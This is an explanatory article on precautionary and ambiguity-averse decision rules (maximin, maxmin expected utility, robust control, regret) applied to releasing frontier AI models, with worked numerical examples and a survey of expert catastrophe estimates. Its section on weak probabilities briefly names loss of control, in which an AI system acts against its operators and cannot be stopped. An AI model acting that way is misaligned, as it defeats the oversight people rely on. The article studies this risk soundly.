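# Precautionary and Ambiguity-Averse Decision Rules for Releasing Frontier AI Models

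## Why the risks of an AI release lack credible probabilities

Precautionary and ambiguity-averse decision rules are for choices in which one possible outcome is a disaster and nobody can credibly say how likely it is. Environmental agencies, drug regulators and bank supervisors have worked with such rules for decades. The best known is the precautionary principle, under which a lack of scientific certainty does not excuse inaction against a serious threat. The same problem now arises whenever someone must decide whether to release a new generation of general-purpose AI models from companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. A cost-benefit analysis of the release would be difficult even if the chance of catastrophe were known. Nobody knows that chance, and more data of the usual kind would only partly help.

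### Risk, ambiguity and ignorance

In 1921 two economists, Frank Knight in the United States and John Maynard Keynes in Britain, separately argued that some uncertainties have no measurable probability. A roulette wheel has a fixed number of pockets, so a gambler can work out the odds. Keynes contrasted it with the prospect of a European war, or the price of copper twenty years ahead, about which "We simply do not know." The legal scholar Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, applies the distinction to regulators. (Sunstein dates that Keynes passage to 1921; it comes from an article of 1937.)

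A decision-maker faces risk when they know the possible outcomes and their probabilities. If they know the outcomes but have no credible probabilities for them, they face what Sunstein calls Knightian uncertainty and decision theorists often call ambiguity. If they don't know the possible outcomes either, they face ignorance. A developer who worries that a model could help someone make a biological weapon, but cannot say how likely that is, faces ambiguity. The developer faces ignorance when a model could cause a harm that nobody has thought to test for.

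Ambiguity comes in degrees. Sunstein uses the term "bounded uncertainty" for cases where people know only that a probability lies within a range, such as 10% to 20%. A range from 1.99% to 2% is practically risk, while a range from 1% to 99% is close to unbounded uncertainty, where the evidence rules out almost nothing. Problems can move along this scale as people learn more, which is one argument for waiting, though waiting has drawbacks too.

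Many economists reject the idea that some risks have no probabilities. They argue that anyone can state a probability if pressed, and that a person's choices between bets will reveal one anyway. Sunstein answers with an example from the political theorist Jon Elster. A political scientist could be made to give a probability that Norway will be a democracy in the year 3000, but it is doubtful that anyone would act on it. The dispute is therefore mainly about whether such probabilities deserve any weight in a decision.

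### Ellsberg's urns

Daniel Ellsberg, an American economist, made the best-known case in 1961 that people treat ambiguity differently from risk. *Catastrophic uncertainty and regulatory impact analysis* (Farber, 2022) describes the two-urn version of his argument. The first urn holds equal numbers of red and blue balls, and the second holds red and blue balls in unknown proportions. A correct bet on the colour of a drawn ball pays $100. Most people choose the first urn whether they are asked to bet on red or on blue.

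No single probability fits both choices. Let *p* be the probability that a ball from the second urn is red. Someone who prefers the first urn for the red bet must think that *p* is less than 0.5. Someone who prefers the first urn for the blue bet must think that 1 − *p*, the probability of blue in the second urn, is less than 0.5, which means that *p* is greater than 0.5.

This preference for known odds is called ambiguity aversion. It differs from risk aversion, the preference for a sure $50 over a coin toss for $100. Both urns offer a gamble between $100 and nothing, so risk aversion gives no reason to favour either.

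A range of probabilities does fit the choices. A person might think the share of red balls in the second urn could be anything from 40% to 60%, and judge each bet by its lowest chance of winning. They would then give red and blue a 40% chance each in the second urn, compared with 50% each in the first.

People have long disagreed about whether ambiguity aversion is sensible or a mistake. Farber thinks it may be irrational in the laboratory, where subjects know exactly what could be in the urn, but much more reasonable outside it. If two models of a situation have completely different implications, probably nobody understands the situation, and both models may be wrong. Outside the laboratory, the urn might contain green balls that nobody mentioned, or the promised payoff might never arrive. An AI release seems closer to this case than to the experiment.

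### What a release is

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model that is among the most capable of its day. Lawmakers need criteria they can check. *Regulating Uncertainty* (Carey, 2025) explains that the European Union's AI Act looks at whether a model's capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, a standard that rises as those models improve, and at how much computing power went into training it.

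Release means making a model available outside the company that developed it. With hosted access, the model stays on the company's servers and users reach it through an app or a programming interface. The company can watch for misuse, add filters and withdraw the model. With open weights, the company publishes the model's parameters (the numbers that training produced), so anyone can download, run and alter the model, and nobody can recall those copies. Companies can also widen access gradually, starting with a small group of approved users.

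*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) points out that companies often use their most advanced systems only internally at first, and that outsiders know far less about how companies make that decision than about how they decide on public launches.

Before a release, a company decides whether to release the model, in which form and under what conditions. Ziosi and colleagues describe how other safety-critical industries make such decisions. The developer estimates the severity and likelihood of each harm and compares the result with a level of acceptable risk fixed in advance. If the risk is too high, the developer adds safeguards and estimates again, and withholds the product until the remaining risk is acceptable. In American aviation, the Federal Aviation Administration sets the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents. This works because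 aircraft make millions of flights and investigators count the crashes. Frontier AI developers cannot complete the procedure because they lack credible estimates of how likely the harms are.

### Why the probabilities are weak

The most obvious problem is the lack of past cases from which to estimate probabilities. Ziosi and colleagues cite loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, as a risk without relevant historical data. Carey contrasts AI with finance, where "systemic risk" refers to well-documented events such as the 2008 crisis. The AI Act borrows the term, but in Carey's view it stands there for uncertainty about what the models will do to society, not for a measurable quantity.

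A model's abilities and effects also depend on how users prompt it, which tools they connect to it and which other software it runs alongside. A developer who tests the model alone therefore tests only part of what will be in use. Ziosi and colleagues add that a single AI risk may consist of several interacting scenarios, with no dominant one to assign a probability to.

Misuse is also hard to assign a probability because people who want to do harm adapt, unlike physical causes of failure such as metal fatigue. Misusers look for whatever the safeguards fail to cover, so a failure rate measured before release can soon be out of date. Ziosi and colleagues judge methods for anticipating misuse to be immature, and find that most organisations do not even list misuse scenarios systematically.

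These problems are worse for some AI risks than for others. The FBI reported cybercrime losses of $10.3 billion in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025. Risk researchers can start from that record, break an attack into steps and estimate how much easier AI assistance makes each one. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, which covers a survey of its standing expert panel in May and June 2026, gives median forecasts for 2031 of $46 billion in reported losses if AI progress is slow and $70 billion, about 50% more, if it is rapid. When the institute asked the same panel about an AI-caused global catastrophe, the forecasts for slow and rapid progress differed by a factor of five. The degree of ambiguity therefore varies among AI risks, and those that are fairly well bounded tend not to be the ones that could kill millions.

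### What the experts estimate

Researchers lack frequency data on these risks, so they have turned to expert opinion. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists in late 2025 about 24 kinds of AI risk. The survey had three rounds, and between rounds the specialists could read one another's reasons and revise their answers. The *Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk* reports the answers of 59 people at a February 2026 meeting on existential risk. AI researchers at large last answered a comparable question in 2023, and *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reprints the wording and the results. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes a 2024 project with 22 people chosen because they disagreed.

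| Who answered | Event and deadline | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 272 specialists (Saeri and colleagues) | More than 1 million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses or comparable harm from dangerous AI capabilities, by 2030 | Mean 21.5% |
| Standing expert panel (Forecasting Research Institute) | AI-caused deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years, by 2100 | Median 2% if AI progress is slow, 10% if rapid |
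| 59 AI safety leaders (*Survey of AI safety leaders on x-risk*) | Human extinction or permanent disempowerment, by 2100 | Median 25%, range 5% to 95% |
| 1,321 AI researchers, 2023 (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*) | Human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, no deadline | Median 5%, mean 16.2% |
| 22 people who disagreed (Forecasting Research Institute) | Existential catastrophe, by 2100 | Concerned group 20%, sceptical group 0.12% |

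Estimates from well-known individuals differ even more. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) lists the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy's at 99.99%, while *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists that of Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds of human extinction within a decade at over 10%, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). Geoffrey Hinton, another neural network pioneer, has said 10% to 20%, but has also said that anyone who gives such numbers "is really just making a wild guess."

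Part of this spread is an illusion, because the questions differ. The specialists whom Saeri and colleagues consulted gave 21.5% to catastrophe from one kind of AI risk by 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave at most a one-in-four chance, by 2031, to any AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion of damage. The two percentages look alike, but the first group's threshold for deaths was 20,000 times higher. (Its definition also took in intangible harms, such as a collapse of democratic norms, so the match is loose.)

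Forecasts also depend on how the question is worded and who answers it. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), median forecasts for human-level AI moved by more than 69 years depending on whether the question was about automating labour or about machines able to do most professions as well as a typical person. About 20,000 researchers received the 2023 survey, and 2,778 took part. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the main American AI society, declined, and he objects in Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* that the questions presuppose an existential threat. The audience of a public event at Harvard gave a median of about 50% on much the same question to which AI researchers had given 5%.

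Surveys of attitudes do not provide a credible probability either. Karanam, in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, concludes from a survey of more than 4,000 researchers that they are mostly not concerned. Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reports a survey in which more than half of respondents favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Someone could favour this whether they put the risk at 1% or 50%.

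The 2024 project is the clearest evidence of disagreement, because both sides answered the same question with the same deadline and still differed by a factor of about 170. Track records do not settle which side is more reliable. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that subject experts and "superforecasters" (generalists with proven forecasting records) did about equally well on 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Even if one group had clearly done better on questions a few years out, that would be weak evidence that its forecasts for 2100 are more accurate.

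The spread from 0.12% to 20% shows only the range of people's opinions. A probability range in Sunstein's sense comes from evidence that rules out the values beyond it, and without such evidence the true figure could lie outside the spread. Nor does the disagreement show that the risk is small. Saeri and colleagues say that their figures summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies. This makes it hard to apply the remark in MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the study's own website, that a 10% chance of catastrophe over five years would be intolerable under most risk frameworks. The remark would hold for a 10% figure of the kind used in aviation or nuclear safety assessments, but this one is a summary of beliefs.

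These estimates also concern AI as a whole, over years or decades, whereas a regulator or company has to judge how much risk one model adds. Even if everyone agreed on 10% by 2100, they would still not know that amount. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, the mathematician Gowers (2026) notes that cutting the probability of extinction by 0.1% would save more than eight million lives in expectation. But nobody can say whether holding back a particular model would cut the probability by 0.1%, by a thousandth of that, or not at all.

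### Two ways to be wrong

Someone still has to decide, and can make two kinds of mistake. A missed harm is permitting something dangerous, and a false alarm is restricting something safe. Suppose a parent brings a home-made cake to a school party where one child has a nut allergy, and the teacher must serve it or put it away. Serving the cake would be a missed harm if it contains nuts, and putting it away would be a false alarm if it doesn't.

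The burden of proof determines who loses if the evidence is inconclusive. If no one is sure whether a cake contains nuts, a school that requires the parent to show it is nut-free won't serve it, while a school that requires the teacher to show it contains nuts will. The standard of proof is how strong the evidence must be, for example the parent's word, a list of ingredients or a laboratory test. A stricter standard for the parent means fewer missed harms but more false alarms, and only better evidence can reduce both.

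A false alarm about a frontier model withholds whatever good it would have done in medicine, research or ordinary work, while a missed harm could be irreversible. Because the evidence about catastrophe is so often inconclusive, whichever side carries the burden of proof, the developer or the regulator, will usually lose.

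## Decision rules that work without a single probability

Decision theorists have proposed several rules for choosing when nobody can put a single credible probability on disaster. The rules often recommend different choices, and applying them all to one invented example shows where and why they differ.

A developer has finished a model and can release it fully, release it in stages to a slowly growing group of users, or hold it back. The world is either benign, in which case nobody can do catastrophic harm with the model, or harmful. The developer values the results like this:

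| Option | Benign world | Harmful world |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | +100 | −1,000 |
| Staged release | +70 | −200 |
| Hold | 0 | 0 |

Staged release does less good in the benign world because most users wait longer, but it also does less damage in the harmful world because the developer can stop widening access if someone notices the harm early enough. The values are utilities, so they already include any dislike of risk, and any caution the rules add comes only from ambiguity.

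Let *p* be the probability that the world is harmful. The expected value of an option is its benign value times (1 − *p*), plus its harmful value times *p*. This gives 100 − 1,100*p* for full release, 70 − 270*p* for staged release and 0 for hold. A developer who trusted a single estimate of 2% would release the model fully, since full release is then worth 78 and staged release 64.6. But if the evidence shows only that *p* lies between 1% and 20%, full release is worth anything from 89 down to −120, and staged release from 67.3 down to 16.

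### What the range settles by itself

Sometimes a range is enough. A break-even analysis finds the probability at which two options are equally good, so that the developer only has to judge which side of that point the truth lies on. The break-even probability *p*\* for options *a* and *b* solves

*V*(*a*, *p*\*) = *V*(*b*, *p*\*)

where *V*(*a*, *p*) is the expected value of option *a* when the harmful world has probability *p*. Full release and staged release break even at 3.6%, full release and hold at 9.1%, and staged release and hold at 25.9%.

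Sunstein recommends break-even analysis to regulators whose uncertainty is bounded. In one of his examples, a regulation costs $100 million and brings benefits of between $150 million and $5 billion. The regulator should go ahead even without knowing where in that range the benefits will fall, because the smallest benefit exceeds the cost. The method fails when the range is too wide. If a technology is worth $900 million and might do exceptionally serious harm of unknown probability, the break-even probability is easy to calculate, but nobody knows whether the actual probability is above or below it.

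In the release example, staged release is better than hold at every probability from 1% to 20%, because the break-even point between them is above 20%. *Objective and Subjective Rationality* calls such a preference "objectively rational", because the preferred option does at least as well as the other under every probability in the set. Anyone who accepts the range and the values has a reason to reject hold, however they feel about ambiguity. Full and staged release can't be ranked this way, because their break-even point, 3.6%, is inside the range.

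Under the principle of insufficient reason, someone who knows nothing about the probabilities treats them as equal. Sunstein considers this arbitrary, and the example supports him. If the benign and harmful worlds are equally likely, full release is worth −450 and staged release −65, so the developer should hold. If every value of *p* between 1% and 20% is equally likely, the average is 10.5%. Full release is then worth −15.5 and staged release about 41.7, so the developer should release in stages. The principle gives no reason to treat the two worlds as equally likely rather than the values of *p*.

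### The worst outcome and the worst probability

Maximin is the simplest of the cautious rules. The developer finds the worst outcome of each option and chooses the option whose worst outcome is least bad:

choose *a* to maximise min over worlds *s* of *u*(*a*, *s*)

where *u*(*a*, *s*) is the value of option *a* in world *s*. Abraham Wald, a statistician, built a theory of statistical decisions on this idea in the 1940s. The worst outcomes here are −1,000, −200 and 0, so a developer who follows maximin holds the model back.

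Maximin ignores probabilities, so the developer would hold the model back even if the chance of the harmful world were one in a billion. In this example, holding it back is also worse than staged release under every probability that the evidence allows. Philosophers and lawyers have set out conditions under which such caution may still be justified, but it is hard to defend for someone who accepts that range of probabilities.

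In 1989 the economists Gilboa and Schmeidler published a rule that does use the range, maxmin expected utility. The developer works out the expected value of each option under the least favourable probability in the range, and chooses the option for which that figure is highest:

choose *a* to maximise min over *p* in *C* of *V*(*a*, *p*)

*C* is the set of probabilities, here 1% to 20%. At 20%, full release is worth −120, staged release 16 and hold 0, so the developer releases in stages. Despite their similar names, maximin ranks options by their worst possible outcome, whereas maxmin expected utility ranks them by the lowest expected value that the evidence allows.

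Gilboa and Schmeidler derived the rule from axioms, which are conditions on a person's preferences. Standard expected utility theory includes an independence axiom. If you prefer option *f* to option *g*, you should also prefer a lottery between *f* and some third option *h* to the same lottery between *g* and *h*. Gilboa and Schmeidler require this only when *h* is equally good in every state of the world. They weakened the axiom because mixing two ambiguous options can cancel out the ambiguity.

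In Ellsberg's urn, the proportions of red and blue balls are unknown. Someone who is indifferent between betting on red and betting on blue can toss a fair coin to decide, which makes their chance of winning exactly 50% whatever the urn contains. Under Gilboa and Schmeidler's uncertainty aversion axiom, a person who is indifferent between two options never considers a lottery between them worse than either.

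They proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy these two axioms, together with ordinary ones such as transitivity, chooses as if applying maxmin expected utility with some set *C*. Conversely, anyone who chooses this way satisfies the axioms. The person's choices determine *C* uniquely, unless the person is indifferent between all options.

The theorem thus derives *C* from choices, not from evidence, which makes *C* hard to interpret. Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, separate what a person believes from how much they dislike ambiguity, and they criticise the older rule for mixing the two. Suppose one regulator acts as if the range were 1% to 20%, and another as if it were 1% to 40%. Their decisions alone would not show whether the second regulator read the evidence differently, or read it the same way and is more cautious.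 If *C* must contain exactly the probabilities that the evidence leaves open, then everyone who uses the rule must take the most pessimistic attitude available and count only the worst probability in the range.

### Softer forms of caution

The economist Leonid Hurwicz suggested in 1951 that people weigh the worst case against the best. With a weight α between 0 and 1 on the worst case, the rule becomes

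choose *a* to maximise α × (worst value of *a*) + (1 − α) × (best value of *a*)

Farber (2012), in *Uncertainty*, proposes an α-precautionary principle for regulators. Officials would identify the best and worst plausible cases and choose α, the weight given to the worst. When α is 1, only the worst case matters. Lower values also guard against losing the benefits of the best case, a risk that most versions of the precautionary principle ignore.

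Applied to expected values over the range, the rule gives full release a score of 89 − 209α and staged release a score of 67.3 − 51.3α, so the developer releases fully if α is below about 0.14 and in stages otherwise. If the developer instead applies the weights directly to the two worlds, as Hurwicz did, full release scores highest only when α is below 0.036, and hold scores highest when α is above 0.26. A developer with an α of 0.3 would therefore release in stages under the first version and hold under the second.

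In this example, choosing α amounts to choosing a single probability of 1% + 19% × α, because every release does worst at the top of the range and best at the bottom. An α of 0.14 corresponds to the 3.6% break-even point, so a regulator who could not defend 3.6% as an estimate would have to defend 0.14 as a judgement about how cautious to be. Farber would probably see that as an advantage, because officials would make the value judgement openly instead of leaving it hidden in technical analysis. But α is no easier to derive from evidence than *p* was.

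The smooth ambiguity model of Klibanoff and colleagues uses the whole range instead of its two ends. The decision-maker gives each candidate probability a weight μ(*p*) for how credible it is. They then apply a curve φ to the expected value under each candidate, and take the weighted average:

choose *a* to maximise Σ μ(*p*) × φ(*V*(*a*, *p*)), summed over the candidate values of *p*

If φ is a straight line, the model reduces to ordinary expected value. If φ is concave, a drop in expected value counts for more than an equal rise, which is how the model represents ambiguity aversion. Klibanoff and colleagues have in mind cases such as a manager who consults several experts, gets a different probability from each, and has some view of how far to trust each of them.

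Suppose one expert tells the developer 1% and another says 20%, and the developer weights them 90% and 10% respectively, for an average probability of 2.9%. Without ambiguity aversion, the developer releases fully, since full release is worth 68.1 and staged release 62.2. With constant ambiguity aversion, represented by φ(*x*) = −(1/*k*)*e*^(−*kx*) with *k* = 0.01, full release is as good as a certain 35.4 and staged release as good as a certain 60.8, so the developer releases in stages. As *k* grows without limit, the result approaches that of maxmin expected utility.

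The model is more flexible than maxmin expected utility but needs more information. Farber objects that people facing true uncertainty may be unable to assign numerical weights to the candidate probabilities, and thinks the model fits best where the uncertainty is fairly tightly bounded. A developer who can justify the 90% and 10% weights is close to having an ordinary probability.

### A penalty for distance

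Engineers developed robust control to steer machines whose behaviour their equations describe only roughly. The economists Lars Hansen and Thomas Sargent brought the idea into economics, notably in *Robust Control and Model Uncertainty* (2001). The decision-maker starts with a reference model, such as a best estimate of *p*, and suspects that it is somewhat wrong. They then imagine an opponent who can replace the estimate with a worse one, but pays a penalty that grows with the distance between the two:

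choose *a* to maximise min over *q* of [*V*(*a*, *q*) + θ × *R*(*q*, *p*₀)]

Here *p*₀ is the reference probability and *q* is the opponent's replacement. *R* is the relative entropy, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. With two worlds it equals *q* ln(*q*/*p*₀) + (1 − *q*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*₀)). The number θ represents trust in the reference model, and a higher θ means a larger penalty for the opponent for moving away from *p*₀. QuantEcon's *Certainty Equivalence and Model Uncertainty* presents a version for decisions over time, in which the opponent can distort the model in every period.

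With the 2% estimate as the reference and θ set to 500, the opponent raises the probability of catastrophe to about 15.6% against full release, where a catastrophe means a loss of 1,000, but only to about 3.4% against staged release. With the penalties included, full release scores 25.6 and staged release 62.9, so the developer releases in stages. A higher θ means the developer trusts the estimate more, so full release is best when θ is above about 1,160 and holding is best when it is below about 56.

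This rule needs no fixed range, which helps when any limits would have to be made up. It does require choosing θ, and few regulators would have a sense of whether 50 or 500 is reasonable. *Robust Control and Model Misspecification* (Hansen, Sargent and colleagues, 2004) connects the approach to maxmin expected utility. If the opponent faces a maximum distance instead of a penalty, the probabilities it can reach form a set like *C*.

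Hansen and Sargent's *Risk, ambiguity, and misspecification* later distinguished two worries that a single range can hide. A decision-maker may not know how much to believe each of several models, or may suspect that all of them are slightly wrong. In the release example, the developer has the first worry if two studies imply different values of *p*. It has the second if it suspects that both studies rest on a mistaken account of how people misuse AI models. A range drawn around the two results would not allow for that mistake.

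### Regret

The statistician Leonard Savage proposed comparing each option with the best one in hindsight. Under his rule of 1951, minimax regret, the decision-maker works out the largest shortfall that each option could leave and chooses the option for which it is smallest:

choose *a* to minimise max over *p* in *C* of [*V*(best option at *p*, *p*) − *V*(*a*, *p*)]

The economist Charles Manski has argued for this rule in medicine and public policy, where data often give only a range for how well a treatment works.

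At 1%, full release is best, so staged release falls short by 21.7 and hold by 89. At 20%, staged release is best, so full release falls short by 136 and hold by 16. The largest regrets are therefore 136 for full release, 21.7 for staged release and 89 for hold. The developer releases in stages because that option has the smallest maximum regret.

The developer can also calculate regret over the two worlds instead of the range. In the benign world, full release is best, so staged release has a regret of 30 and hold has a regret of 100. In the harmful world, hold is best, so full release has a regret of 1,000 and staged release has a regret of 200. Hold now has the smallest maximum regret, at 100. The values are the same as before, but the developer no longer uses the information that the harmful world is fairly unlikely.

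Unlike the worst-case rules, the regret rule counts the forgone benefits of a safe model as a loss. Oddly, adding an option can also reverse its ranking of two others. Suppose the probability range is 1% to 17% and staged release is impossible. Full release has a maximum regret of 87 and hold has 89, so full release ranks slightly higher. If staged release becomes available, the maximum regret of full release rises to 111 while hold stays at 89, so hold ranks higher. A company could therefore change how a regulator ranks two options by proposing a third.

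### How much depends on the range and the rule

The table lists what each rule requires from the developer besides the values of the outcomes, and the decision it leads to in the example.

| Rule | What the developer must supply | Choice |
|---|---|---|
| Expected value | One probability (2%) | Full release |
| Maximin | Nothing more | Hold |
| Maxmin expected utility | A range (1% to 20%) | Staged release |
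| Weighted best and worst case | A range and a weight α | Full release if α is below 0.14, otherwise staged |
| Smooth ambiguity | Candidate probabilities, their weights and a curve φ | Staged release with the inputs above |
| Robust control | A reference probability and a penalty θ | Any of the three, depending on θ |
| Minimax regret over the range | A range | Staged release |
| Minimax regret over the two worlds | Nothing more | Hold |

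Staged release does well partly because the example's numbers make it a good compromise. More generally, people who agree on all the values and evidence can still disagree about the decision because they use different rules.

The range matters just as much. Keep its bottom at 1% and move only the top:

| Top of the range | Maxmin expected utility | Minimax regret over the range |
|---|---|---|
| Below 3.6% | Full release | Full release |
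| 3.6% to 6.2% | Staged release | Full release |
| 6.2% to 25.9% | Staged release | Staged release |
| 25.9% to 58.9% | Hold | Staged release |
| Above 58.9% | Hold | Hold |

Under maxmin expected utility, a company that wants full release needs to persuade the regulator only that the highest probability of catastrophe in the range is 3%, while an opponent who wants a hold needs to persuade it that the highest is 30%. Expert forecasts of AI catastrophe are too far apart and too general to settle that argument. The rules turn the dispute about probability into a dispute about which probabilities are too extreme to take seriously. That may be easier to settle, but only if some evidence bears on the extremes.

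Robust decision making varies the disputed inputs instead of settling on one value for each. Robert Lempert and other researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, developed it for long-term policy problems. As Farber describes it, analysts run a computer model under hundreds or thousands of sets of assumptions and look for policies that do acceptably well across most of them. They then search the results for the conditions under which those policies fail, design new policies to cope with those conditions, and repeat the process, with no single formula for choosing the final policy.

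In the release example, the analysts would vary the −200 as well as *p*, because that figure depends on the developer noticing harm early. If *p* is 20%, staged release becomes worse than hold once the loss exceeds 280. If *p* is 10%, the loss has to exceed 630. Staged release is therefore vulnerable when harm is likely and detected late. The developer might make the first stage smaller or monitor users more closely, then run the analysis again. The analysis can't settle the choice between two robust policies that fail under different conditions, but it shows which facts are worth finding out.

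### Broken plans and refused information

So far the developer has made one decision and learned nothing afterwards. Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) argue in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* that when information arrives between decisions, ambiguity-averse choosers may let sunk costs influence them or turn down free information, and that most economists would consider such behaviour absurd.

Their argument uses an urn with 30 black balls and 60 others that are red or yellow in unknown proportions. A player can win $10 by betting on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". The chance of drawing red or yellow is known to be two thirds, but the chance of drawing black or yellow could be as low as one third. A player who follows maxmin expected utility therefore bets on red or yellow.

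Suppose someone will first tell the player whether the ball is yellow. If it is, both bets win. If it isn't, the choice is between black and red. The urn might contain no red balls, so the worst-case chance of red is zero, and the worst-case chance of black is one third. So the player now prefers black and abandons the plan to bet on red or yellow. A player who foresees this would rather bet without being told, even though the information is free.

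The same thing can happen with a release. Suppose a free evaluation will class the model as type A or type B, with equal chances, and nobody knows which type is more dangerous. If the overall probability of the harmful world is 20%, it could be 38% for type A and 2% for type B, or the other way round. If the overall probability is 1%, it is 1% for both types. Before the evaluation, the range is 1% to 20%, and maxmin expected utility favours staged release, with a worst-case value of 16. After either result, the range is 1% to 38% and the worst-case value of staged release is −32.6, so the developer holds. The developer prefers staged release today and knows that either result will lead to a hold, so it has a reason to refuse the evaluation.

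Siniscalchi (2009), in *Two Out of Three Ain't Bad*, accepts that such cases occur but denies that they are irrational. A theory of choice over time can have at most two of three properties in full: allowing every attitude to ambiguity, dynamic consistency (people carry out their earlier plans), and consequentialism (people consider only what can still happen, not the past or the options they gave up). Someone with a single probability who updates it in the standard way never has to choose between dynamic consistency and consequentialism, because their plans and later preferences always agree.

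Siniscalchi argues that the player declines to hear about the yellow ball because being told would remove their ability to stick to the original bet, not because they dislike information. A player who could commit to a plan would never be worse off for being told, since they could commit to ignoring what they heard. He adds that the information in the urn example is worthless even to such a player, because it makes no new bet possible.

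In his variant, the uninformed player can bet only on "black or yellow" or on red alone. Being told whether the ball is yellow lets the player construct a bet on "red or yellow", which would double the worst-case chance of winning from one third to two thirds. But unless the player commits to that bet in advance, they switch to black on hearing that the ball isn't yellow, and the whole gain disappears.

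Al-Najjar and Weinstein anticipate the comparison with a smoker who throws away the cigarettes. They argue that the smoker is fighting a physical urge, whereas an ambiguity-averse player is fighting a way of thinking that they could give up. Siniscalchi answers that a player who has reconsidered and still has the same preferences is not making a mistake, and that the critics' demand for consistency is itself a matter of taste. This is a fair defence of a private gambler, but it works less well for a regulator, who has to justify decisions to other people and would find it very hard to explain turning down a free safety test.

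The other ways a regulator could avoid that position also have drawbacks. It could commit to staged release whatever the evaluation shows, but in the example this means going ahead when the probability of harm may be 38%. It could instead give up consequentialism and adjust the range of probabilities afterwards so that the original plan still looks best. Two people with the same information could then perceive different amounts of ambiguity merely because they had started from different plans, and Siniscalchi shares some of the critics' misgivings about this.

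Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider developed the approach most popular in applications, which restricts the sets of probabilities a person may start with. Here the developer would have to allow from the start that either type might carry a 38% risk, without assuming that the other type is then safe. The initial range becomes 1% to 38%, and the developer would hold the model back both before and after the evaluation. This makes the plan consistent but removes the option of staged release. *Structured ambiguity and model misspecification* addresses the same consistency problem for the penalty approach, where relative entropy makes consistency harder to achieve. A regulator who adopts maxmin expected utility therefore needs to settle in advance which tests will come before the decision and how their results may change the range.

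## When the worst case should decide

Maximin ignores probabilities, so few people defend it as a rule for every decision. Its defenders try to say when the worst case should decide, and most start from conditions that the philosopher John Rawls set out in *A Theory of Justice* (1971).

### Rawls's conditions and Gardiner's principle

Rawls asked what principles people would choose for their society if they did not know what place they would have in it. He thought they would follow maximin, because their situation has three features, which Sunstein applies to regulation:

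- The chooser cannot assign probabilities to the outcomes, or can do so only very insecurely.
- The chooser "cares very little, if anything," for gains above the minimum that maximin secures.
- The rejected options have outcomes that the chooser can hardly accept.

Rawls called maximin a rule of thumb for special circumstances, and thought the case for it was strongest when a situation had all three features to the highest degree.

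In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner based a version of the precautionary principle on these conditions. He imagines a choice between option A, which brings either $100 or a bullet, and option B, which brings either $50 or a slap on the wrist. Someone who has no idea how likely each outcome is would be wise to choose B, because the extra $50 is not worth the risk of a bullet. Sunstein points out that A might look better if the chooser knew it had a 99.99999% chance of bringing the $100.

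Gardiner recommends precautions against the worst case when Rawls's three conditions hold and the threat is realistic. Without that last requirement, any imaginable disaster would justify precautions. Hopster, a philosopher who writes about climate uncertainty, notes that all scholars of the precautionary principle seem to agree on this requirement.

Gardiner thought one could reasonably argue that climate change and genetically modified crops met the conditions. Sunstein observes that the crops example now looks badly out of date. A confident claim that AI meets the conditions might become just as dated.

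### How well AI releases fit

AI catastrophes come close to meeting the condition on probabilities, but how close depends on the range of possible probabilities. In Sunstein's example, the probability is between 0.02% and 0.05%, and an unqualified maximin rule could still require regulators to eliminate the danger.

*Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* (2023) questions whether missing probabilities should matter so much. It proposes that the precautionary principle is better based on risk-avoidance, or giving more weight to worse outcomes even when their probabilities are known. On that view, a trustworthy estimate that the risk is 2% would not by itself end the case for caution.

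Human extinction or an engineered pandemic would clearly meet the condition on unacceptable outcomes, but most harms from AI models, such as fraud or bad advice, would not, because societies can absorb them. So Gardiner's principle could apply at most to models that could realistically lead to mass death.

The hardest condition to meet is that forgone gains matter little. Sunstein says that eliminating the worst cases associated with AI would also mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, so the condition fails for AI as a whole. But a release decision concerns one model. While the developer holds it back, people lose only its improvement over the models they already have. If a rival sells something similar, they lose very little.

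Unfortunately, the facts that make the forgone gains small tend to make the protection small too, because someone planning an attack also loses very little. The condition fits best when a model has a dangerous ability that few ordinary users need, such as detailed help with pathogens, and the developer can withhold that ability while releasing the rest of the model.

Another reading makes this condition easier to meet. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, the economist Jonathan Aldred takes the condition to mean that some outcomes are so bad that no gain could outweigh them. This is plausible when the gain is money or convenience, but less so when it is a medical advance, because then lives are at stake on both sides.

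The condition also supports some steps better than others. In the release example, moving from full to staged release gives up 30 in the benign world and improves the worst outcome by 800. Moving from staged release to hold gives up another 70 and improves the worst outcome by only 200, so the case for the first step is much stronger. Sunstein thinks regulators can often roughly compare how bad the worst case is with how much they would lose by avoiding it, without using any probabilities.

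Rawls's reasoning also requires that caution can guarantee a minimum outcome. In *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle*, the philosopher of science Daniel Steel makes this explicit by including among Gardiner's conditions that the precaution must be sure to avert the catastrophe. A developer that holds back its own model cannot guarantee this because it does not control other developers' models.

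### Catastrophe on both sides

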